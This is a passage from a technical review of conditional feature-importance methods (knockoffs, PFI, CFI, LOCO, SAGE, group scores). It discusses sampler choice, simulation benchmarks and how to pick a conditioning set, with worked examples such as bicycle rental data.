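For an exact redraw, the left side must be zero, so $s$ would have to equal the conditional variance. The swap condition does not ensure this. In the audit simulation, $s$ was too small, which made some scores too low. But $s$ can also be too large. For two features with a correlation of 0.8, the closed formula gives $s = 0.4$, but the conditional variance is 0.36. Given the other feature, the knockoff then tends to lie on the opposite side of the mean from its original. With a coefficient of 1, the score is 0.80 instead of the 0.72 an exact redraw would give.

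Knockoffs nevertheless give the right answer when a feature adds nothing. If $X_j$ is independent of the target given the other features, the swap condition implies that replacing $X_j$ with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of the features and target unchanged. The expected score is then zero for any value of $s$. In an example by Burk and colleagues, the target is $2X_1 + X_3$ plus noise, and $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$. In a random forest, $X_2$ has a PFI of 0.15 but a knockoff score of 0.004, which is not significantly different from zero. Knockoffs are therefore suitable for testing whether a feature adds anything, but the size of a knockoff score depends on how the knockoffs were built.

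A method can still miss a relevant feature. In Blesch and colleagues' experiment with several conditioning sets, the knockoff method gave $X_3$ a score of zero, although $X_3$ is a direct cause of the target and has a CFI of 0.66 under the true function. A knockoff nearly identical to $X_3$ would explain the zero score.

| Sampler | Main assumption | What the analyst has to fit | When $G$ changes |
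|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian formulas | features are jointly normal | one covariance matrix | no refit |
| Subgroups | no dependence left within a leaf | a tree for each feature and set | refit |
| Adversarial forest | features independent within a leaf | a few forests in total | no refit |
| Residual shuffle | independent additive noise | a regression for each feature and set | refit |
| Knockoffs | swap condition holds for the whole group | one joint construction for each set | refit |

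The R package *xplainfi*, by Burk and colleagues, includes Gaussian, adversarial-forest and knockoff samplers, and a sampler based on conditional inference trees, which also handles mixed data. The knockoff sampler works only with CFI, but the others accept any conditioning set.

### Leaf size as a dial

In tree-based samplers, the number of splits determines where the score falls between PFI and CFI. With no splits, all rows are in one leaf, so shuffling within that leaf is the same as the unrestricted shuffle in PFI. Each further split preserves more of the feature's relationship with the conditioning set. Analysts usually control the number of splits by setting the tree's maximum depth or the minimum number of rows in a leaf.

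Making the groups too small pushes the score below the exact CFI. In a random shuffle of $m$ rows, each row keeps its own value with probability $1/m$. This shrinks the expected score by the same fraction, or 1% for groups of 100, 5% for groups of 20, and half for groups of two. A group with a single row has nothing to exchange, so the score is zero even for a feature that determines the target. This is why the smallest groups in the table score below the exact CFI. With one conditioning feature, groups of 20 rows come close to the exact CFI at both correlations, but with ten, the same 20 rows would spread over a much wider region, and no choice of group size would make the groups both narrow enough and large enough.

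Blesch and colleagues describe the same tension for adversarial forests. Deep trees capture the relationships well, but the redrawn values vary so little that the loss hardly changes and a test can miss useful features. Shallow trees fail to capture some of the dependence, so a test flags too many useless features. They tried minimum leaf sizes of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. At 20, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of about 5%. Very small leaves pushed the rate slightly below 5% and reduced the power to find useful features, while large leaves raised both. They present minimum leaf size as a way to choose a score between the two extremes.

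Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, propose another way to adjust how conditional the score is for random forests. In the restricted shuffle of Strobl and colleagues, another feature helps to define the groups only if its association with the feature of interest passes a threshold. Debeer and Strobl treat this threshold as a parameter. Lowering it admits more features and makes the score more conditional, while raising it excludes features and moves the score towards PFI.

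Changing the threshold and changing the leaf size produce different kinds of intermediate score. The threshold determines which variables are in the set, so the analyst can list them and say what the score is conditional on. A larger leaf makes the conditioning coarser for all the variables at once. The result is still a kind of relative importance, but it is conditional on a leaf's label, and few readers could say what independence given that label means.

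### False positives and power in simulations

A sampler benchmark usually measures a test's false-positive rate and its power. The false-positive rate is the share of features adding nothing to the others that the test still flags. Power is the share of useful features that it flags.

Chamma and colleagues simulated 100 normal features in ten blocks, with the same correlation between all features in a block, and drew 300 rows. The target was

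$$x_1 + 2\log\!\big(1 + 2x_{11}^2 + (x_{21}+1)^2\big) + x_{31}x_{41}$$

plus noise, so five features mattered, each from a different block. They trained a neural network and compared the free shuffle with the residual shuffle over 100 runs, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%. As the correlation within blocks rose from 0 to 0.8, the free shuffle exceeded this rate, while the residual shuffle kept to it throughout. The two ranked useful features above useless ones almost equally well. More data didn't help the free shuffle: with 10,000 rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.8, only the conditional version controlled false positives. A trained network leaves some weight on useless features, and extra test rows only measure the effect of that weight more precisely.

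They then compared nine methods on 1,000 rows and 50 features, with a correlation of 0.8 and five ways of generating the target. The table includes six of the methods.

| Treatment of the feature | Model | False-positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| free shuffle | neural network | not reliably controlled | high |
| residual shuffle | neural network | controlled | high |
| residual shuffle | random forest | controlled | low |
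| knockoffs | random forest | controlled | low |
| removed, model retrained (LOCO) | random forest | controlled | low |
| restricted shuffle of Strobl and colleagues | random forest | not reliably controlled | high |

The residual shuffle had high power with the network but low power with the forest. The network also predicted better, especially when features interacted. So the difference in power comes largely from the model, and the benchmark doesn't show that residuals are better than knockoffs. With the same kind of model, both methods controlled false positives but missed many useful features. The restricted shuffle in the last row uses coarse groups, and its result is as expected for a sampler that preserves only part of the dependence.

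The benchmark also favours the residual shuffle, because all the features were normally distributed and so the assumption about the noise held exactly. Chamma and colleagues also applied the residual shuffle to real data from 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large medical study. When the target was a person's age, it rejected 16 of the 66 brain measurements that the free shuffle had flagged. Nobody knows which of the 16 are redundant. Most variables in this dataset had low correlations, which may be why the two methods otherwise gave similar rankings.

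Blesch and colleagues ran a larger but easier test. They simulated 10,000 datasets, each with 1,000 rows and ten normally distributed features, with coefficients from 0 to 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring features. With a minimum leaf size of 20, the false-positive rate was about 5% for linear models, forests, support vector machines and neural networks. Power rose to 100% as the coefficients grew, except when a linear model was fitted to a nonlinear target. The test was easier because a feature with a neighbour on each side keeps 60% of its variance once all the others are known, compared with only 22% at the highest correlation in Chamma and colleagues' first experiment. The results therefore provide little evidence that the method is reliable when the conditioning set nearly determines the feature of interest.

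Another of their simulations shows the effect of data types. Two of the four features were categorical, with ten levels each, and the model was a random forest. Gaussian knockoffs, with each level coded as its own 0/1 column, detected the useful categorical feature only in very large samples. The adversarial forest and a type of knockoff designed for mixed data did much better, with false positives mostly under control. Averaging over 20 redrawn values per row instead of using one increased power, especially in small samples, and the adversarial forest produced them much faster than the knockoff method.

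Burk and colleagues' benchmarks compare software packages rather than samplers. They ran CFI in *xplainfi* and fippy, with Gaussian sampling and 50 repetitions per feature. The scaled scores were almost identical in the simulation with correlated features. In the bicycle rental data, where they had converted the categories to numbers, the packages scored the year and the working-day indicator differently. Burk and colleagues suspect small differences between the Gaussian samplers, made worse by data that are far from normal. If two versions of one formula can disagree about a feature, an analyst should expect different samplers to disagree more, but these benchmarks don't measure that.

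### Errors that multiply

Reyero Lobo and colleagues explain why CFI can identify useless features even with a mediocre sampler. If a feature is independent of the target given the others, its estimated CFI goes to zero when the sampler converges to the true conditional distribution. It also goes to zero when the model learns not to use the feature, however bad the sampler is. They call this property *double robustness*.

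Under squared loss the reason is visible in a formula. Write $f^*$ for the loss-optimal model and $f$ for the trained one. Let $\tilde X$ be the inputs with an exact redraw and $\tilde X'$ those from the actual sampler. For a useless feature, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(\tilde X) - f(\tilde X')\big)^2 + 2\big(f^*(\tilde X) - f(\tilde X)\big)\big(f(\tilde X) - f(\tilde X')\big)\Big].$$

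Both terms contain the difference between the trained model's predictions for the exact and the approximate redraw. That difference vanishes if the two redraws agree or if the model doesn't respond to the feature. In a linear model, it is the leftover coefficient multiplied by the sampler's error. Both factors shrink as the data grow, so their product shrinks faster than either. With normally distributed features, ten times as many training rows reduce CFI's bias about a hundredfold but LOCO's only about tenfold, because LOCO compares two separately trained models, whose errors have to cancel.

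Shah and Peters propose a test that relies on a similar product. They regress $X$ on $Z$ and $Y$ on $Z$, then check whether the residuals are correlated. The test is valid if the product of the two regressions' mean squared estimation errors shrinks faster than one over the number of rows, so neither regression has to be very accurate on its own. This doesn't contradict their theorem, because the requirement excludes relationships too complex to learn.

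Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested the property on 50 normally distributed features, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and a target made of interactions. They used a lasso to predict each feature from the others, and a combination of forests, boosted trees, support vector machines and a lasso to predict the target. CFI for the useless features stayed close to zero, while the estimates from methods that retrain the model varied more. They also added an artificial useless feature to breast cancer data and varied its correlation with the real ones, and the conditional methods gave it no importance.

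When a feature's CFI score is near zero, the ordinary error bars are unreliable, because the variance of the estimate vanishes along with the score. Reyero Lobo and colleagues criticise the test by Chamma and colleagues for overlooking this. One of their remedies is a rank test that compares each row's loss before and after the redraw. They prove that its false-positive rate is at most the nominal rate plus the total variation distance between the estimated and true conditional distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If it were 0.03, a 5% test would have a false-positive rate of at most 8%. In the cancer data, the rank test found useful features, while a more cautious correction found none. But the analyst doesn't know the distance and, by Shah and Peters' theorem, can't bound it from data without further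 assumptions.

Double robustness concerns only useless features, so it does not protect against a wrong score for a useful one. It is also weakest for near-copies, where it would help most. In the earlier example, the model is $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, the target is $X_1$, and $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance 0.01. The model has not learned to ignore $X_2$, so the score of $X_2$ is right only if the sampler is accurate. If the analyst shuffles $X_2$ within ten groups of similar $X_1$, this useless copy scores 0.02. That is higher than the exact CFI of $X_1$, which is 0.01 even though $X_1$ determines the target completely.

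## How should an analyst choose the set?

A good sampler makes a score accurate for its conditioning set, but it can't show whether that set fits the question. Ewald and colleagues cite a survey in which practitioners had to choose between importance methods and explain their choice. Most relied on superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the results matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is particularly risky when choosing a conditioning set, because each set can give a different score. With ten remaining features, there are 1,024 possible sets for one input, and an analyst who tries enough of them can probably find a score that matches what they expected. It is safer to derive the set from the question before computing any scores.

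### From the question to the set

1. Write the question as a sentence that specifies what else is known. "Does floor area help to predict the price once the number of rooms is known?" already names the set.
2. Decide whether the answer should describe this trained model or the data. If it should describe the data, retraining or a direct test may work better than redrawing.
3. Go through the candidate variables and decide which relationships the redraw should preserve. For a question about the model, these are the relationships that will still hold when the model is in use. For a question about the data, they are the relationships with the variables named in the question. How well a variable predicts the target is irrelevant, and its causal role has to come from knowledge of the subject.
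4. Draw values with the planned set and check how far the new rows are from the real ones, for example by training a classifier to tell them apart.
5. Check the sampler. With an empty set, it should give the same score as a plain shuffle. Adding a variable known to be unrelated to the feature should leave the score unchanged.
6. Report the set with the score, along with the model, the loss and the sampler. For the five houses, a complete statement would be: "Exchanging floor areas among houses with the same number of rooms raises the average error by 18,000 euros."

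The two checks can conflict because a larger set reduces extrapolation but makes sampling harder. If no suitable set passes both, the analyst can retrain the model or score several features together.

| Question | Describes | Conditioning set | Alternative to redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model do when this input changes by itself? | the model | empty, or only relationships that will hold in use | measure the change in the predictions |
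| Can we stop recording this measurement if we keep all the others? | the data | all remaining features | retrain without it (LOCO) |
| Can the measurements in group A replace those in group B? | the data | A, with B redrawn together | train one model on A and another on A and B |
| Does the feature's importance run through the variable Z? | both | a set without Z, then the same set with Z | none that keeps the same model |
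| Is the feature related to the target at all? | the data | none needed | test the two variables directly |

To check whether two cheap blood tests can replace an expensive one, a doctor might resample the expensive test's values given the two cheap ones. The score can then be positive only because the expensive test is related to another feature in the model, such as age. Comparing retrained models avoids this problem.

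### When to retrain or test directly

Ewald and colleagues recommend considering a direct test of independence for all the doctor's questions, especially whether a biomarker is associated with the disease at all. That question involves only two variables, and statisticians have long had correlation, mutual information and kernel-based tests for such pairs. Burk and colleagues likewise say that training a model on one feature alone is rarely useful in practice. They find it more useful to train on a chosen group of features and compare the result with a constant prediction.

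An analyst can also test directly for association given other variables. One such test, by Shah and Peters, correlates the errors of two regressions. It needs no sampler, but it can miss a relationship that is positive in some rows and negative in others, because the products of the errors then cancel.

Ewald and colleagues say it is unclear whether CFI or LOCO is better in practice for deciding whether a measurement can be dropped. LOCO is usually easier to estimate when retraining takes little compute and the features nearly determine each other.

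However, retraining can make a useless feature look important. Burk and colleagues simulated 5,000 rows with the target $2x_1 + x_3$ plus noise, and a fourth feature, $X_4$, that is unrelated to everything. Removing $X_4$ and retraining a random forest raised the average error by only 0.004, but the adjusted p-value was below $10^{-32}$. The likely reason is that, by default, the software chooses each split from a random subset of the features, whose size is the square root of the total, rounded down. The subset has two features when there are four in total, but only one when there are three, so the second forest was worse for reasons unrelated to $X_4$. The p-value is evidence that the two forests differ, but not that $X_4$ carries information about the target.

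### Daily bicycle rentals

Ewald and colleagues illustrate the choice with data on bicycle rentals for 731 days, with 12 features describing the weather and the calendar. In their example, a data scientist trains a random forest that explains 90% of the variance in the test data, with a typical error of 623 rentals per day. She wants to know how the features are associated with rentals, so she computes PFI and LOCO under squared loss. Both methods place temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six features, but in different orders. (A later passage gives LOCO's top six as weather type, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday, which leaves out humidity and the day count.)

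The PFI ranking describes the forest. A high score for temperature means that the forest's error rises sharply when each day receives the temperature of a random other day. Some of that rise comes from January days that receive July temperatures, a combination the forest never saw in training. The ranking doesn't establish that temperature is associated with rentals, because that inference requires temperature to be independent of the other features given the number of rentals. Temperature depends on the season, even among days with the same number of rentals. The data scientist can find out whether temperature and rentals are associated by testing just those two columns.

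Ewald and colleagues conclude from the LOCO ranking that at least weather type, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday are associated with rentals given all the other features. This can't be right for season, month and weekday, because the day count identifies the date, which determines all three. Once the day count is known, they can't add any information about rentals, so an exact CFI would be zero for each of them, whatever the model.

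Their LOCO scores can be positive because the rule for LOCO assumes optimal models. To work out the weekday from the day count, a forest would need a separate split for nearly every day, and 731 rows are far too few for it to learn the weekly pattern that way. The score shows that this kind of forest predicts better with a weekday column. That is a good reason to keep the column, but analysts don't need to record the weekday separately because they can calculate it from the date.

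The data scientist might also ask whether temperature matters beyond the time of year. Neither ranking shows this, but an intermediate set containing only the month could. Each day would then receive the temperature of another day in the same month, so the score would measure how much the forest relies on the difference between warm and cold days within a month. The data have about 61 days for each calendar month, so a simple shuffle within months is feasible, although a test set would have fewer.

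With this set, temperature still loses its relationship with weather type, so a rainy day can receive the temperature of a sunny one. Adding weather type to the set would prevent this but make the groups smaller. If the question is about rentals rather than the forest, the data scientist could instead compare a model trained on the month alone with one trained on the month and temperature.

### A test for extrapolation in random forests

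PFI takes little compute, so an analyst may want to know whether free shuffling causes much extrapolation before using a method that takes more. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a test of this for random forests.

The test measures how far an input is from the training rows in its leaf, the group of rows whose average target the tree predicts for that input. Suppose a tree trained on the five houses puts the three six-room houses, with 150, 160 and 170 square metres, in one leaf. A six-room house of 150 square metres differs from them by 10 square metres on average. If a shuffle reduces its area to 30 square metres, it stays in the same leaf, but the average difference rises to 130.

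For a whole forest, Foote and Krizanc average the distance $d$ from an input $x$ to all the training rows that share a leaf with it. With $\mathcal{L}_t(x)$ for the training rows in the leaf of tree $t$, the average is

$$A(x) = \frac{\sum_t \sum_{x' \in \mathcal{L}_t(x)} d(x, x')}{\sum_t |\mathcal{L}_t(x)|}.$$

This distance is positive even for real rows, so the test needs a baseline. Before training, Foote and Krizanc add a column of random numbers that is independent of everything else. They then shuffle the feature of interest and the random column separately and compute $A$ for each test row in both cases. The statistic is the average difference between the two distances.

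The null hypothesis is that this difference is zero on average, so shuffling the feature causes no more extrapolation than shuffling the random column. To get a p-value, Foote and Krizanc randomly swap the two distances within each row, recompute the average many times, and count how often the new average is more extreme than the original. The distance depends on the features' units, so an analyst should put the features on a common scale first.

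In simulations with 500 rows, two features with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median for independent features was well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between the sine and cosine of a random angle, which are uncorrelated. The results were much less clear for features with a correlation of 0.25, where the middle half of the p-values ran from about 0.3 to 0.7. In an exact test, half of the p-values for independent features would be below 0.5. Fewer than half were in these simulations, so the test appears to be conservative and can miss mild extrapolation. Foote and Krizanc advise against relying on the usual threshold of 0.05.

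They treat conditional importance as the truth and any higher PFI as inflated, which is only partly justified. One of their simulations has two groups of three features, with a correlation of 0.75 within each group, and two independent features. If the target is the sum of all eight features plus noise, as in their first simulation, every feature has a PFI of 2 under the true function, while CFI is 0.71 for the correlated features and 2 for the independent ones. The forest's PFI ranked the independent features last, which is a real error, since all eight should tie. But even without extrapolation error, PFI would exceed CFI for the correlated features, because the two scores measure different things.

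Foote and Krizanc recommend conditional importance or retraining when a user finds extrapolation. This is sound advice for questions about the data, but not necessarily for questions about the forest's mechanism. A rejection also doesn't identify which set to use instead. To check a planned set, an analyst could redraw the feature conditional on it, compute the same distances, and see whether they fall to the random column's level.

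The test fails when there are many features, because the distances between rows become nearly equal. In simulations with 50 to 150 rows and up to 250 features, the p-values of dependent features rose as the number of features grew, whichever distance measure Foote and Krizanc used. To address this, they combine features before testing. For prostate cancer data with 630 genes, they tested seven weighted sums of genes. The three sums with the lowest p-values also had the largest gaps between PFI and CFI, although 34 test rows were too few for strong evidence.

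### Does averaging over all sets remove the choice?

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) seems to avoid choosing a set because it averages over all of them. It applies Shapley values to the model's accuracy instead of a single prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the reduction in expected loss when the model uses only the features in $S$ instead of always giving its average prediction. As before, a feature's score is its average contribution over all orderings of the features.

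But $v(S)$ again has a marginal version, which breaks the relationships between available and missing features, and a conditional version, which preserves them. The analyst therefore still has to choose between the two to compute the average.

Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, shows how much the choice of set can matter. The model, $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_3$, ignores $X_2$, which has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$. All features have variance 1. Gnasso measures the loss against the model's full prediction instead of the target, so $v(S)$ is the output variance that the features in $S$ explain.

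| Feature | Coefficient | Conditional SAGE | Marginal SAGE | CFI | PFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 2 | 2.72 | 4.00 | 2.88 | 8 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 1.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |

The term $2x_1$ has a variance of 4. If $X_2$ is added before $X_1$, it explains $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of that variance, or 2.56. If it is added after $X_1$, it explains nothing new. The two orders are equally likely, so the score for $X_2$ is the average, 1.28. Under marginal SAGE, $X_2$ gives no information about the missing $X_1$, so its score is zero.

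In 60 simulated datasets of 500 rows, the conditional estimate for $X_2$ differed significantly from zero every time, and the marginal estimate did so in 5% of cases, as expected by chance. Gnasso rightly says that the two scores measure different things. The conditional score measures how much information each feature gives about the model's output. Gnasso describes it as a statement about "model-internal feature use", but that doesn't fit a score of 1.28 for a feature that the model never uses.

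The two numbers behind the average are more useful to the doctor than the average. The 2.56 shows that $X_2$ is a good substitute when $X_1$ is unavailable, and the zero shows that $X_2$ adds nothing when $X_1$ is known. The doctor can't recover either fact from the average, 1.28, alone. Ewald and colleagues prove that for a loss-optimal model, a non-zero conditional SAGE score implies that the feature is associated with the target given *some* set of other features, but the score doesn't identify the set. They give no such rule for marginal SAGE. In their five-feature simulation, most of the marginal SAGE scores for the linear regression were negative.

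Gnasso's applications show the same limitation. The concrete-strength and California house-price datasets each have eight features, and all of them were significant. This is unsurprising for a score that gives credit to anything correlated with a useful feature, and it doesn't help an analyst decide which feature to drop.

The average also depends on which features are in the table. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of $X_2$ to Gnasso's example, and the model ignores it too. $X_2$ is now credited with 2.56 only when it comes before both its copy and $X_1$, which happens in a third of the orders. Its score falls to 0.85, the copy also gets 0.85, and the score of $X_1$ falls from 2.72 to 2.29, even though the model hasn't changed and the new column adds no information. An analyst who averages over all sets therefore has to choose which columns to include and how to fill in the missing ones,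 instead of choosing a conditioning set.

Conditional SAGE is also hard to estimate, because it requires the distribution of many missing features at once. In Gnasso's example, 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time for $X_1$ and 70% for $X_2$. In a similar simulation with a correlation of 0.9, coverage was 73% and 68%, and it did not improve with more data.

### How well models recover each kind of importance

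Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, match different definitions to different decisions. They recommend a feature's predictive value on its own for screening features or finding a cheap substitute, its value given all the others for deciding whether to collect it, and Shapley importance when several correlated measurements capture the same thing and have to share the credit. (They call the first of these "marginal importance". It comes from training a model on one feature alone, and is not the same as PFI.)

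One of their examples shows that the definitions can disagree completely. $Z$ and $W$ are independent, the target is $ZW$ plus noise, and $Q$ is a substitute for $Z$ with no effect of its own. The table gives the exact scores when every feature has variance 1 and $Q$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $Z$.

| Score | $Z$ | $W$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on its own | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value given all the others (LOCO) | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
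| Shapley importance | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| PFI of the optimal model $zw$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |

None of the three features predicts the target on its own, because $Z$ raises the target when $W$ is positive and lowers it when $W$ is negative. An analyst who screened the features one at a time would therefore discard them all. $Q$ receives some Shapley credit because it helps predict the target when $W$ is known and $Z$ isn't.

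Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used simulations with known importance to test whether tabular foundation models recover these quantities. Such a model, pretrained on many tables, takes the labelled rows of a new table as context and predicts other rows without further training. The study compared two of these models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of gradient-boosted trees and an elastic net. It covered 48 settings, combining 200 or 1,000 rows, 10 or 50 features, correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within pairs of features, and four kinds of target.

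| Importance | Measure and type of target | Foundation models | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | share of selected features that truly matter, nonlinear | 0.91–0.94 | 0.77–0.85 |
| Given all the others | rank correlation with the truth, interactions only | 0.73–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Shapley | rank correlation with the truth, nonlinear | 0.80–0.81 | 0.79–0.82 |

The foundation models had a clear advantage for importance on its own, a smaller one for importance given the other features, and almost none for Shapley importance. One exception came with 1,000 rows, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and a target made only of interactions, where the boosted trees selected the right features for LOCO 75% of the time on average, compared with 67% for TabPFN-3 and 57% for TabICLv2. The elastic net did well on linear targets but badly on interactions, where only 37% of the features it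 selected by LOCO were right.

Part of the advantage may come from the study's design. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned the boosted trees once on all features and reused the settings for models with a single feature, which probably made those models overfit. They computed Shapley importance only with ten features and gave the procedure the true distribution of the features, so the study doesn't show how any of these models would perform with an estimated sampler. The results give an analyst with a question about the data a reason to try a foundation model to approximate the loss-optimal model, but the analyst still has to decide which kind of importance to measure.

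### Scoring near-duplicates as a group

None of these methods works well for scoring near-duplicate features individually. Gnasso recommends giving features with correlations of about 0.9 or more a single shared score.

To score a group $J$, the analyst redraws all its features together from $P(X_J \mid X_G)$, which preserves their relationships with each other. In a free shuffle, each row takes all of the group's values from one other row. The package by Burk and colleagues supports group scoring for PFI, CFI and relative importance, and can also remove a group and retrain the model.

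In the example of two thermometers that always agree, the first thermometer's PFI ranged from 0 to 200 across three equally accurate models. If the analyst replaces both readings with the pair from another row, the readings still agree and all three models predict that row's temperature, so the pair's joint PFI is 2 for every model. Shuffling the two columns separately would break their agreement and give 182 for the model $10x_1 - 9x_2$. The joint score correctly shows that temperature matters, whichever model training produced. But it doesn't show that $10x_1 - 9x_2$ would fail badly if one thermometer broke, so an analyst concerned about faults still needs each thermometer's own PFI.

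A group can also score lower than its members. Suppose a model predicts risk as age minus medication, where both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Each feature has a PFI of 2, but the group's is only 0.4, because older patients take more medication and the two effects mostly cancel. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, found the same pattern in simulations. A model may therefore use a group's features even when the group's score is low.

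Bosschieter and colleagues use a different measure, which applies only to generalized additive models. These models add up separate functions of the features, sometimes with extra terms for pairs. A group's importance is the average absolute value of its features' combined contribution to the prediction. Computing it requires no redrawing. The measure doesn't involve the target, so it describes the model's output and not its accuracy.

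One study measured the importance of groups of features for predicting symptoms of depression, using data from 1,396 visits by 521 adolescents, with 154 features in nine groups. Five of the groups were more important than the most important single feature, emotional stability. The top group, life events and trauma, contains many highly correlated features, only five of which ranked in the top 20 individually. In a second study, of 105,336 patients with hip replacements, a group of community characteristics such as income and education levels was about eight times as important as race for predicting death within 90 days. Because this compares a whole group with one personal characteristic, it provides little information about any single community variable.

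An analyst who groups features still needs to choose a conditioning set, because groups can be redundant too. In the study of adolescents, a model trained on the top three groups was almost as accurate as one trained on all nine, even though each of the other six had a substantial score. To decide which groups to stop measuring, the researchers would need a score that conditions on the remaining groups, or a comparison of retrained models.

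The calendar features in the bicycle data are a natural group. The season, month and weekday each have a CFI of zero given the day count, so scoring them separately could suggest that the calendar hardly matters. If the data scientist redraws all the calendar features together, each day receives the complete date of another day. If the conditioning set contains temperature and weather type, that date comes from a day with similar weather, and the score measures how much the forest relies on the calendar beyond the information in those two features.
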